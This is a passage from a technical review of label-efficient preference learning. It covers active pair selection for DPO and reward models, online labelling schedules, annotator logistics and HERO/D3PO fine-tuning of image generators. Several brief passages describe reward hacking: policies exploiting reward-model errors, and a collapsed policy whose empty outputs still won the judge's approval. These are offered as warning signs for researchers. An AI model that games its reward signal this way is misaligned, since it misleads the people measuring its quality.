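Half of those 200 labels go to the single near-tie, which makes the guarantee less useful for fine-tuning. The guarantee counts every misordered pair as equally bad, but a policy that produces the worse of two near-equal outputs loses almost nothing. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the policy trained with it.

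### One pair from thirty models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of selection for policy training. The researchers took about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection and had 30 open models answer each one. The models came from 12 families and had between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. To estimate utilities, the researchers trained 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model, whose weights they left unchanged.

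The procedure handled 64 prompts at a time. For each prompt, a criterion selected two of the 30 answers, and a judge model, Qwen3-235B, scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer with the higher average score became the preferred one. The researchers then trained the 20 networks on the new labels before starting the next batch. They used the finished dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model.

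They compared several criteria:

- InfoMax selects the pair with the greatest uncertainty.
- DTS draws a random utility for each answer from within its margin of error and takes the highest, then draws again for the second answer.
- MaxMinLCB takes the answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then the rival most likely to beat it.
- DRTS works like DTS but takes the lowest draw for the second answer.
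- DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest plausible gap.

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on minimising regret, the quality lost by showing poor options while learning. In the apology example, DTS would never show D, while DRTS would almost always show it.

| Criterion | Answers to label per prompt | Average score, preferred answer | Average score, rejected answer | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
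|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

*Results from ActiveUltraFeedback. Gains are in percentage points over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.*

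The two gap-seeking methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did far better than random choice for DPO, and the other active methods did worse. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers but paired them with other excellent answers. InfoMax mostly picked small models, whose quality was hard to predict. Only one method, which labels pairs by model size alone, trained a better policy than DRTS, but its reward model was much weaker.

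With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. The advantage of the two methods is also less certain for reward models. Across five random seeds, the average policy gains were 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still well above random selection, but the reward model gains were 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as for random pairs in the main experiment.

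The policy advantage held on three other sets of prompts but depended on the training loss. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs gave a gain of 16.6 points on the full dataset, compared with 18.1 for DRTS and 17.5 for DeltaUCB. With IPO, another alternative, the gains were 12.3 points for random pairs, 15.8 for DRTS and 12.6 for DeltaUCB. The gap-seeking methods still needed fewer labels to reach these gains.

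The gain from DRTS and DPO also depended on the mix of models. It fell from 11.2 points to 1.7 when the answers came from only the 15 largest models, but was 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest. A team can therefore use fewer than 30 models, as long as some are weak. Generating all the answers took about 600 GPU-hours, which suggests about 50 GPU-hours for 5,000 prompts.

These results may not hold for a team that relies on human labels. The judge's scores agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time on a separate benchmark. The selection also started from a reward model already trained on a lot of preference data, and a team in a new domain may not have such a model.

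### Selecting among the policy's own outputs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit when the outputs came from the policy itself. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with DPO on fresh samples from the current policy. Their active method first chose the prompts on which the policy's outputs were least predictable. Among those, it chose the pairs with the largest difference in $s_\theta$, the score inside the DPO loss. They describe the method as uncertainty-based, but its second step favors large score gaps.

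Reward models or versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels. Random choice had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of policy, judge and type of prompt, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. In one of those six, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with active selection.

Active selection was also slow. A cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds instead of 9, about 20 times as long. This matters when a model supplies the labels within seconds, but less with human annotators, who are much slower anyway.

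Active selection helped in some runs where training tended to collapse, meaning that the policy lost general abilities while its win rate stayed high. On harmlessness prompts with a weak reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 points on standard benchmarks with random pairs and only 0.4 with active selection. But it did not help reliably. On UltraFeedback prompts with the same judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

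Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on two sources of prompts, with three random seeds and no human labels. They did not test diversity-based selection, and larger models may behave differently. Their results are therefore good evidence against this method but weaker evidence against active selection in general.

### Close pairs or distant pairs

ActiveUltraFeedback favours distant pairs, but Yang, Cui and colleagues recommended close ones in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024). They sampled eight answers per prompt from a LLaMA-3-8B policy already trained with one round of DPO, and measured the gaps between answers with the policy's own $s_\theta$. Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps worked best, followed by random pairs, then the pairs with the largest gaps. The order was the same when they ranked pairs across the whole dataset instead of within each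 prompt.

One possible explanation is that reward models and DPO need different pairs. A reward model has to learn the size of utility differences, and the Fisher calculation showed that close pairs give the most information about this. DPO first needs labels that push the policy in the right direction. When training starts, every label pushes the preferred output's score up by 0.5 and the other's down by 0.5. If the outputs differ by 3 units of utility, 95% of labels name the better one, so the average push on its score is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45. If they differ by 0.2, the average push is only 0.05, because the labels nearly cancel out.

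This may be why InfoMax did about as well as random choice for reward models but worse for DPO. But it can't explain the disagreement with Yang and colleagues, who also used DPO.

The source of the outputs is a more likely explanation. Thirty models of very different sizes produce outputs that vary widely in quality, whereas one policy's answers to the same prompt may all be about equally good. DRTS failed when it used only large models, which fits this explanation. But distant pairs can also help when all the outputs come from one model, as the result for the best and worst of 128 showed. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for images. Of the six possible pairs of four images, training on the pair with the largest reward gap worked better than training on all six, and training on the pair with the smallest gap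 worked worst.

In both of those cases, the gap came from the scores that also determined the labels, so it was known exactly. Yang and colleagues had only the policy's own scores, which predicted the labels poorly. The output with the higher score was the right winner only 63% of the time even for the largest gaps within a prompt, compared with 55% for the smallest. A large gap in $s_\theta$ also means that the policy already separates the two outputs. If it has them in the right order with a gap of 2, the push from another label is 0.12, instead of 0.5 at a gap of zero. Their result may therefore be more a reason to avoid labelling what the policy has already learned than a reason to choose near-ties. It also fits Oh and colleagues' finding that selecting large gaps in $s_\theta$ rarely beats random choice.

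Theory does not settle which outputs to show the annotator. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO converges faster on pairs with large gaps in both reward and the policy's own probabilities, provided that the two agree. However, that result concerns training speed, not the number of labels.

Label noise is another reason to doubt that close pairs would work as well with people. Yang and colleagues treated a fixed reward model's labels as the truth, so even a near-tie had a definite right answer. An annotator who follows Bradley–Terry would pick the worse of two outputs 45% of the time if their rewards differed by 0.2. None of these experiments measured human errors on the selected pairs, so the size of this effect is unknown. Close pairs can also take people longer to judge. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that close pairs remain useful if the training handles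 them properly.

The evidence favours distant pairs for DPO when a good predictor, separate from the policy, can find them, but the most extreme pairs may not be the best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that DPO worked best when the preferred output was near the top and the rejected one was two standard deviations below the average, not at the very bottom. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, the worst of 30 samples is on average about two standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of four is only about one below. Overly extreme pairs are therefore a concern mainly for teams that draw many samples per prompt.

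### Which criterion to use

A sensible start is to have annotators label about 200 random pairs. The labels give an estimate of how often the predictor agrees with people, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and can also be used to train a first policy for later comparison.

For DPO, pairs with a large predicted gap in quality work best if the outputs come from models of clearly different strength and annotators usually agree with the predictor on such pairs. If annotators agree with it only about 63% of the time, random pairs are safer. Random pairs are also the better default when all the outputs come from the policy and the only predictor is the policy's own score. In that case, a similarity measure can still remove near-copies with almost no extra computation.

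A reward model needs labels from many prompts and across the full range of output quality. An optimal design can help if useful features exist and the team has to fix the questions in advance. Labels on close pairs are noisier, so these pairs are worth using mainly when the reward model will have to choose between outputs that are all good.

Several signs suggest that selection is failing:

- **The preferred and rejected outputs are about equally good.** With MaxMinLCB, their average scores were 4.86 and 4.68.
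- **A few models or prompts supply most of the pairs.** InfoMax concentrated on small, erratic models. When the researchers trained on its pairs with IPO, the policy's accuracy on maths problems fell from 76% to almost zero.
- **The win rate rises while the outputs get worse.** In one of the runs by Oh and colleagues, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to none, yet the judge still preferred the policy to its starting point more than 70% of the time. Reading a few dozen outputs would have exposed this at once.
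- **The policy is no better than one trained on the same number of random pairs.** The rest of the budget should then go to random pairs.

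## Collecting labels while the model trains

A team can buy all its labels before training starts. Or it can buy some, train on them, and spend the rest on the outputs of the improved policy. The second plan is harder to organise, but it may need far fewer labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, reported a tenfold saving. The team, at Google DeepMind, compared four schedules:

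| Schedule | Source of the labelled outputs | Training | Pair shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Once, after the last label | Random |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Small update after every 64 labels | Random |
| Online with exploration | Current policy | Small update after every 64 labels | Pair with the most uncertain prediction |

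The periodic schedule requires more computation as the rounds get shorter, because each round trains a new reward model on all the labels so far. With 200,000 labels, eight equal rounds take 4.5 times as much reward-model training as a single round, and rounds of 64 labels would take more than 1,500 times as much. The online schedules avoid this by continuing training from the previous weights.

### Why labels on old outputs are worth less

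Suppose training has made the policy's typical output as good as the best 1% of the starting policy's outputs. The reward model now has to tell outputs of that quality apart. Both outputs are that good in only one of every 10,000 random pairs from the starting policy, so 200,000 offline labels would include about 20 such pairs. The policy may also now produce outputs unlike any the annotators have seen, and training can exploit the reward model's errors on them.

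Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and training with simulated annotators. Each round labelled the latest policy's outputs for 1,000 prompts. In one version, the reward model learned only from the newest labels, and the policy restarted from its original weights each round. The fourth round still gave a clearly better policy than the first. Under heavy optimisation, the first round's policy collapsed but the fourth's did not. Both reward models learned from the same number of labels, so the gain came from which outputs were labelled. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward model 70 million.

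In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) described 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. After each batch of comparisons by human annotators, they trained a reward model on all the labels so far and checked how often its predictions matched the annotators' choices on each batch.

| Latest labels in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
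|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

*Agreement of Meta's reward models with annotators on batches from late 2024.*

Within a month, a reward model's accuracy fell from about 72% to 57%, not far above chance, and recovered once it had labels from the new batch. On comparisons from live conversations between annotators and the model, the September reward model scored 61% on its own batch and 50 to 51% on later ones. The product and its users changed between batches along with the policy, so the drop probably overstates the effect of the policy alone.

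The labelled outputs can come from a slightly older copy of the model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy that generated outputs for a reward model to label. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 53% when the copy stayed at the starting weights, 82% when they updated it every 10 training steps, 79% at every 5 steps and 83% at every step. A second judge gave lower win rates but the same pattern. On maths problems, updating every 100 steps was as good as updating at every step. Periodic updates captured nearly all the benefit, which matters for human annotators because they can't answer between two training steps.

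### From a batch of prompts to 64 questions

Asghari and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. In their exploration schedule, they take 64 prompts at a time and sample 16 outputs for each from the current policy. The annotator sees one of the 120 possible pairs for each prompt.

To choose it, the algorithm needs to know where the reward model is unsure. The reward model's last layers, called a head, produce its score. The researchers added 100 more heads, each of which gives its own score:

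$$r_z(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + f_z(x,y) + g_z(x,y), \qquad z = 1, \dots, 100$$

Here $r_0$ is the main estimate, $f_z$ is a small network with fixed random weights, and $g_z$ is a slightly larger network trained on the labels. The heads differ because each has its own $f_z$. All 100 heads train on the same labels, so each $g_z$ learns to cancel its own $f_z$ on familiar outputs, and the scores agree. The scores remain scattered on unfamiliar outputs, where $g_z$ hasn't been trained to cancel $f_z$. The extra networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters, so this takes much less compute than training 100 separate reward models.

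For every pair, each head gives a Bradley–Terry probability that the first output wins. The algorithm picks the pair whose probabilities have the largest variance across the heads. The table illustrates this with invented predictions from five heads for three pairs of the apologies to the neighbour.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first output wins | Average | Variance | Information in the label |
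|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 bits |
| A and D | 0.95, 0.97, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.0002 | 0.003 bits |
| B and C | 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.092 | 0.30 bits |

The heads all predict that A and B are about equally good and that A beats D, so a label on either pair would not show which heads are right. For B and C, the heads' predictions conflict, so any answer counts against some of them. A criterion based only on the average prediction could not distinguish this pair from A and B, because both averages are 0.50. A label on B and C would give about 100 times as much information, in bits, as one on the next-best pair.

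In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The heads had not yet seen any labels at that point, but their random parts already differed more on outputs that the language model represents differently. At the start of training, the method therefore works much like choosing pairs for diversity.

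### Updating the reward model and the policy

After 64 answers, the algorithm adjusts the main reward model with the usual pairwise loss. It then adjusts each $g_z$ separately with the same loss, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

Next it updates the policy, using the new reward model and not the annotator's answers directly. For an output y and a rival y′, the change in the policy's weights is

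$$\Delta\theta = \left(p - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

where p is the predicted probability that y beats y′. The term $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more likely. The second term holds the policy near $\bar\pi$, a moving average of its own recent versions. In ordinary RLHF the reference stays frozen, but here it follows the policy, which can travel a long way as long as it moves gradually.

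Each labelled prompt supplies four such updates. Two come from the pair the annotator saw, taken in both orders, and two from the outputs with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the 16. The algorithm then also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs for 64 further, unlabelled prompts, so a label affects many outputs besides the two it compares.

This may explain why exploration helped here, although Oh and colleagues found that active selection with DPO rarely beat random choice. In DPO the policy trains directly on the labelled pair, whereas here the pair only has to improve the reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, and it did only somewhat better than the offline schedule.

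The small constant ε, called an affirmative nudge in the paper, prevents a collapse in performance. In the paper's tests, earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided it, but both gave a lower final win rate. With p = 0.8 and no nudge, the update strengths are +0.3 for the better output and −0.3 for the worse one. With ε = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the strengths become +0.35 and −0.25.

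The paper does not explain why this works. One plausible reason is that pushing an output's probability down is riskier than pushing it up. The probability can't rise above 1, but its logarithm can fall without limit, and the lost probability has to go to other outputs, which may be nonsense. Making the upward pushes slightly stronger keeps the policy closer to outputs it already produces.

### A tenfold saving and a thousandfold forecast

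The exploration schedule needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline schedule reached with 200,000. The periodic and plain online schedules came in between. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes from both fresher outputs and better-chosen pairs.

The paper also forecasts that a million labels with exploration would match a billion collected offline, a gain of 1,000 times. Nobody has measured this. The researchers fitted a curve to the results of each of the two schedules and extended it:

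$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here w(n) is the win rate against the starting model after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the curve crosses 50%, and the exponent b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. The text gives no values for a and b, but the two headline gains are enough to compare b with and without exploration. If exploration goes from 20,000 labels to a million, a factor of 50, the offline schedule must go from 200,000 to a billion, a factor of 5,000, to match its win rates. Since 50 to the power 2.2 is about 5,000, b must be roughly 2.2 times as large with exploration.

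The forecast is very sensitive to that ratio. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230 times. The training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each, so a billion offline labels is 5,000 times as many as it contained. The formula also assumes that both schedules would eventually reach a 100% win rate. If either levels off below that, the forecast fails.

The tenfold result was measured, but only on one 9-billion-parameter model and without human labellers. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements, made the choices instead. It drew each choice at random from a Bradley–Terry probability, so the choices were noisy, but the noise had exactly the form that the algorithm assumes. The same reward model computed the win rates, so a policy that exploited its flaws would have looked successful.

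The researchers write that they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the work, and the prompts came from an internal collection. No independent replication or trial with human annotators seems to have appeared. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, seems to be the only published criticism of any length. It accepts the local result but doubts that the scaling would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

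### Related methods save less

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that a reward model can be trained with far fewer labels when uncertainty guides the choice of questions, but the policy was left unchanged. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in other earlier work at two to five times.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) is the closest later test. Its method also uses an ensemble, but mainly to decide which prompts need an annotator. The policy generates 20 outputs for a prompt, and each ensemble member scores them. If the members mostly agree on the best output, the ensemble labels a pair. Otherwise, an annotator provides the label. The ensemble's labels train only the policy, because a reward model trained on its own predictions would reinforce its mistakes.

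| Model | Online DPO, random pairs | SEA, an earlier active method | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400 labels) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

*Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and labels used, from* AERO.

AERO did better than online DPO with about half the labels. Its win rates are close to SEA's except on Qwen, so its advantage over SEA is mostly that it uses fewer labels. When Singhal and colleagues instead picked the same share of prompts at random for the annotator, the average win rate was lower at every budget, so the choice of prompts mattered. They tested this on the smallest model, with three runs.

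These results support the idea that exploration helps, but they don't confirm DeepMind's tenfold reduction in labels. AERO's baseline was already online, so the comparison leaves out one of the two sources of that reduction. Its simulated annotator never made a mistake, and the results for the 8-billion-parameter model come from a single run.

### Keeping annotators busy

Simulated annotators answer immediately and are always available, but human annotators take time to answer and may have to wait for the next batch. Suppose eight people each need two minutes per comparison, so they finish a batch of 64 in 16 minutes. If the computer then takes three minutes to update the models and generate new outputs, the annotators spend 16% of their paid time waiting. For 20,000 labels, this adds 16 hours to 83 hours of labeling.

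These proportions are realistic. *Rule Writing or Annotation* describes an early trial of active selection with live annotators, in which seven graduate students marked phrases in batches of 50 sentences. A batch took them 17 minutes on average, and they rested for the roughly three minutes the computer needed to choose the next one. But times per batch ranged from 8 to 30 minutes, so if several annotators share one batch, the quick ones may wait much longer for their colleagues than for the computer.

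The simplest remedy is to let annotators work on one batch while the model trains on the previous one. The questions then come from a slightly outdated policy, which does little harm if the results of Lanchantin and colleagues carry over to people. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) lists this option and others, such as using a small, fast model to choose the questions and a larger one for the final training.

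Longer waits are acceptable in some projects. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 language-technology practitioners for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, and the practitioners described 33 recent projects with active selection and human annotators. Waits between batches ranged from under a minute to a week, and more than half of the respondents would accept a full day. But the respondents were mostly researchers and engineers, not people paid by the hour, and most of the projects used small models such as BERT. Where active selection had disappointed them, they blamed a lack of suitable tools or the effort of setting it up more often than the waits.

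Continuous collection also makes changes in the annotators' standards harder to handle. With offline collection, the team can shuffle the questions so that a gradual change in standards affects all kinds of output equally. With online collection, outputs from later versions of the policy don't exist until late in the project. If annotators become stricter or more tired over the weeks, their labeling changes at the same time as the policy, and the reward model can't separate the two effects.

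*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes one way this could happen. It hypothesizes that annotators under sustained strain start to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user. The paper includes a plan for testing this but no results. If the hypothesis is true, an online schedule could make the problem worse, because the policy would produce more such answers while the same strained annotators kept judging them.

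Mixing a fixed set of early pairs into each later batch helps detect shifts in labeling. With 100 repeated pairs and about 75% agreement, the standard error is around 4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large shift. Stable instructions also help. Nie and colleagues changed their guidelines as little as possible, and they credit this for labels from different months working well together. Their December reward model agreed with the September labels slightly better than their September model had. They did adjust both the guidelines and the mix of data when a model version began to overuse emoji.

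### How to divide the budget between rounds

There are arguments for collecting labels early in training, because they improve the policy that produces all the later outputs, and for collecting them late, because the labeled outputs are then closest to those of the final model.

Yang and colleagues compared three ways to divide 30,000 prompts over three rounds of DPO, using a reward model as the annotator. The percentages are win rates against answers from GPT-4.

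| Prompts per round | Judged by the reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 each | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

They recommend spending more of the labeling budget in the early rounds, but the evidence is weak. Equal rounds do better under one judge and shrinking rounds under the other. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so each GPT-4 win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest win rates. The safest conclusion is that a team shouldn't save most of its budget for the end.

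Having several rounds seems to matter more than their relative size. In the same study, training in three rounds, with 5,000 selected pairs in each, worked better than a single round on all 30,000 prompts. With random pairs, however, the policy improved for only one or two rounds and then got worse.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came within three rounds. They got the best results by training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was most reliable, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model rarely recovered under the next.

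The amount of training between rounds also needs a limit. Meta's twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model trained on user conversations, but in 43.7% according to the one trained on internal conversations. When users tried it, the measure of how much they chatted fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

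For a small team, three or four rounds of roughly equal size are a sensible default, with a somewhat larger first round if the starting reward model is weak. Annotation companies often deliver labels in weekly batches, which leaves time to retrain between batches. Updating after every 64 labels makes sense mainly for a team that already has the software and a steady supply of annotators.

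## Fine-tuning an image generator with about a thousand human judgements

Image generators are well suited to training with few labels, because people can judge a picture at a glance. Most of them are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers, called the initial noise, and a network guided by the prompt removes a little of that noise at each of 20 to 50 denoising steps. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of the experiments below, works on a compressed form of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into an image. Below, x is the prompt, $z_T$ the initial noise, $z_t$ the latent with t steps left, and $z_0$ the final latent. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the same prompt and noise always give the same image, so one can select an image for a prompt by selecting its initial noise.

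### From 851,000 pairs to 5,000 marks

In 2023, Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models and called the result Diffusion-DPO. They trained on the Pick-a-Pic collection, which has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts after ties are removed, according to *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Judging all those pairs at five seconds each would take about 1,180 hours.

The usual substitute for the output probabilities that DPO needs is a measure of how well the model can clean up the image. We add known noise ε to the finished picture and ask both the policy and the reference model to predict that noise. The score inside the DPO loss is then approximately

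$$s_\theta(x, z_0) \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, x)\rVert^2 - \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(z_t, x)\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the two predictions. An image scores high if training has made the policy better than the reference at restoring it.

D3PO, also from 2023, needed far fewer labels because it aimed at one problem at a time and collected them during training. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, treated each denoising step as a separate decision. A single step is a draw from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. They applied the DPO loss to every step:

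$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(z^w_{t-1} \mid z^w_t, x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^w_{t-1} \mid z^w_t, x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(z^l_{t-1} \mid z^l_t, x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^l_{t-1} \mid z^l_t, x)}\right)\right]$$

The superscripts w and l mark the preferred and the rejected image. The method assumes that every step towards the preferred image was better than the matching step towards the rejected one. This assumption is crude, but it gives 20 training examples per pair and avoids storing the computations for all the steps at once, which would have taken over 100 gigabytes of graphics memory.

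Their best-known task was drawing hands, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually deforms. They generated images for the prompt "1 hand" in groups of seven that shared the same initial noise. A person marked the deformed ones, and each unmarked image counted as better than each marked one. They did this for five rounds of 1,000 images each. Making images safer took ten rounds of 1,000 images. Getting the model to follow varied prompts took 40,000 pairs and 16 evaluators.

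Many of the marks on hands were probably wasted. Only about 12% of the original model's hands were normal. If the seven images in a group were independent, 41% of groups would contain no normal hand and so yield no pair to train on. Images that share their initial noise tend to look alike, so the real share may have been higher.

### One round of HERO

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, starts by generating a batch of 64 or 128 images for a single prompt and saving the initial noise and final latent of each. An evaluator marks every image good or bad against a written standard (for a hand, exactly five fingers, exactly one thumb and a possible pose), so the marks aren't strictly preference labels. The evaluator then picks the best of the good images, which is a best-choice label.

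A small network then learns to place the images in a space where distance reflects the person's judgements. It has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it turns each final latent into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. Its training loss compares three images at a time, so the researchers call it a triplet loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{\, d(\text{best}, \text{good}) - d(\text{best}, \text{bad}) + 0.5,\; 0 \,\big\}\Big]$$

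Here d is the distance between two images, computed by a few extra layers on top of the embedding. The paper prints a similarity in place of d, but minimising that version would push the good images away from the best one. If a good image is 0.2 from the best one and a bad image is 0.5 from it, the loss is 0.2. Training keeps moving the images until the bad one is at least 0.5 further from the best than the good one is.

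For the prompt "photo of one blue rose in a vase", about 23 of the 64 images in a first batch are good. Combining the best image with each of the other 22 good ones and each of the 41 remaining images gives 22 × 41 = 902 triplets. Because they all share the same best image, they hold much less information than 902 independent triplets would, but there are enough of them to train a small network.

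The embedding turns the marks into a continuous reward. Each image's reward is the cosine similarity between its embedding e and that of the best image:

$$R(z_0) = \frac{e(z_0) \cdot e(z_0^{\text{best}})}{\lVert e(z_0)\rVert \, \lVert e(z_0^{\text{best}})\rVert}$$

The best image gets a reward of 1, and an image that barely passed gets less than one that nearly won.

The rewards then train the generator through an existing reinforcement learning method called DDPO. It changes the weights in the direction

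$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \frac{p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)}{p_{\text{old}}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)\; R(z_0)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the batch. Each denoising step becomes more likely in proportion to the reward of the image it led to, or less likely if that reward is negative. The ratio corrects for changes to the model since it produced the images. Hiranaka and colleagues train only on the last few steps, which cuts the training time per batch on the hand task from 595 seconds to 150.

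The next batch doesn't start from fresh noise. The algorithm takes the saved noise of a chosen image and disturbs it slightly:

$$z_T \sim \rho\, \mathcal{N}\big(z_T^{\text{best}},\, 0.1\, I\big) + \frac{1-\rho}{G} \sum_{\text{good}} \mathcal{N}\big(z_T^{\text{good}},\, 0.1\, I\big)$$

With probability ρ, the method starts a new image from the noise that produced the best image. Otherwise, it starts from the noise that produced one of the G good images, picked at random. It then adds random numbers with a variance of 0.1, which is small compared with the noise's own variance of 1. With ρ = 0.5, about half of the next 64 images are variations on the favourite.

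### Five minutes of marking

On every task except hands, an evaluator marked 64 images in each of eight batches and chose the best image in each batch, for a total of 512 marks and 8 best choices. Hiranaka and colleagues timed a mark at about half a second and a best choice at three to five seconds, so the whole job took a little under five minutes. A best choice is quick here because the evaluator has just looked at every candidate, which is the exception described earlier where a best choice is worth the time.

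The hands task took nine batches of 128 images, or 1,152 marks and 9 best choices. At about half a second per mark and ten seconds per best choice, that is 11 minutes of judging, compared with 42 minutes for D3PO's 5,000 marks at the same speed. Each batch takes 74 seconds to judge, and the evaluator then waits 150 seconds for training, plus the time to generate new images, so one person could easily handle two or three prompts in parallel.

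### Results on hands and four other prompts

After 1,152 marks, 34.2% of the hands HERO generated were normal, up from 11.9% for the original model. D3PO reached 33.3% after 5,000 marks. This is the basis for the paper's headline claim that HERO is four times as efficient. The researchers suggest that each best choice might count as 20 marks, which would lower the figure to 3.75.

I would put little weight on the exact ratio.

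Hiranaka and colleagues took D3PO's figure from the D3PO paper, so different people judged the two methods' hands as normal or not. Both methods still deform about two hands in three.

The other four prompts tested counting, physical plausibility and taste. Each of three evaluators trained a separate model for every prompt and then judged 64 images from each method.

| Method | Blue rose | Black cat | Narcissus | Mountain |
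|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35% | 42% | 41% | 41% |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | 48% | 37% | 28% | 94% |
| DreamBooth, four chosen images | 48% | 45% | 85% | 92% |
| DDPO with a general reward model | 71% | 56% | 62% | 38% |
| HERO | 81% | 75% | 91% | 99.5% |

*Share of images that met the task's written conditions. The general reward model comes from a separate test with 200 images per task.*

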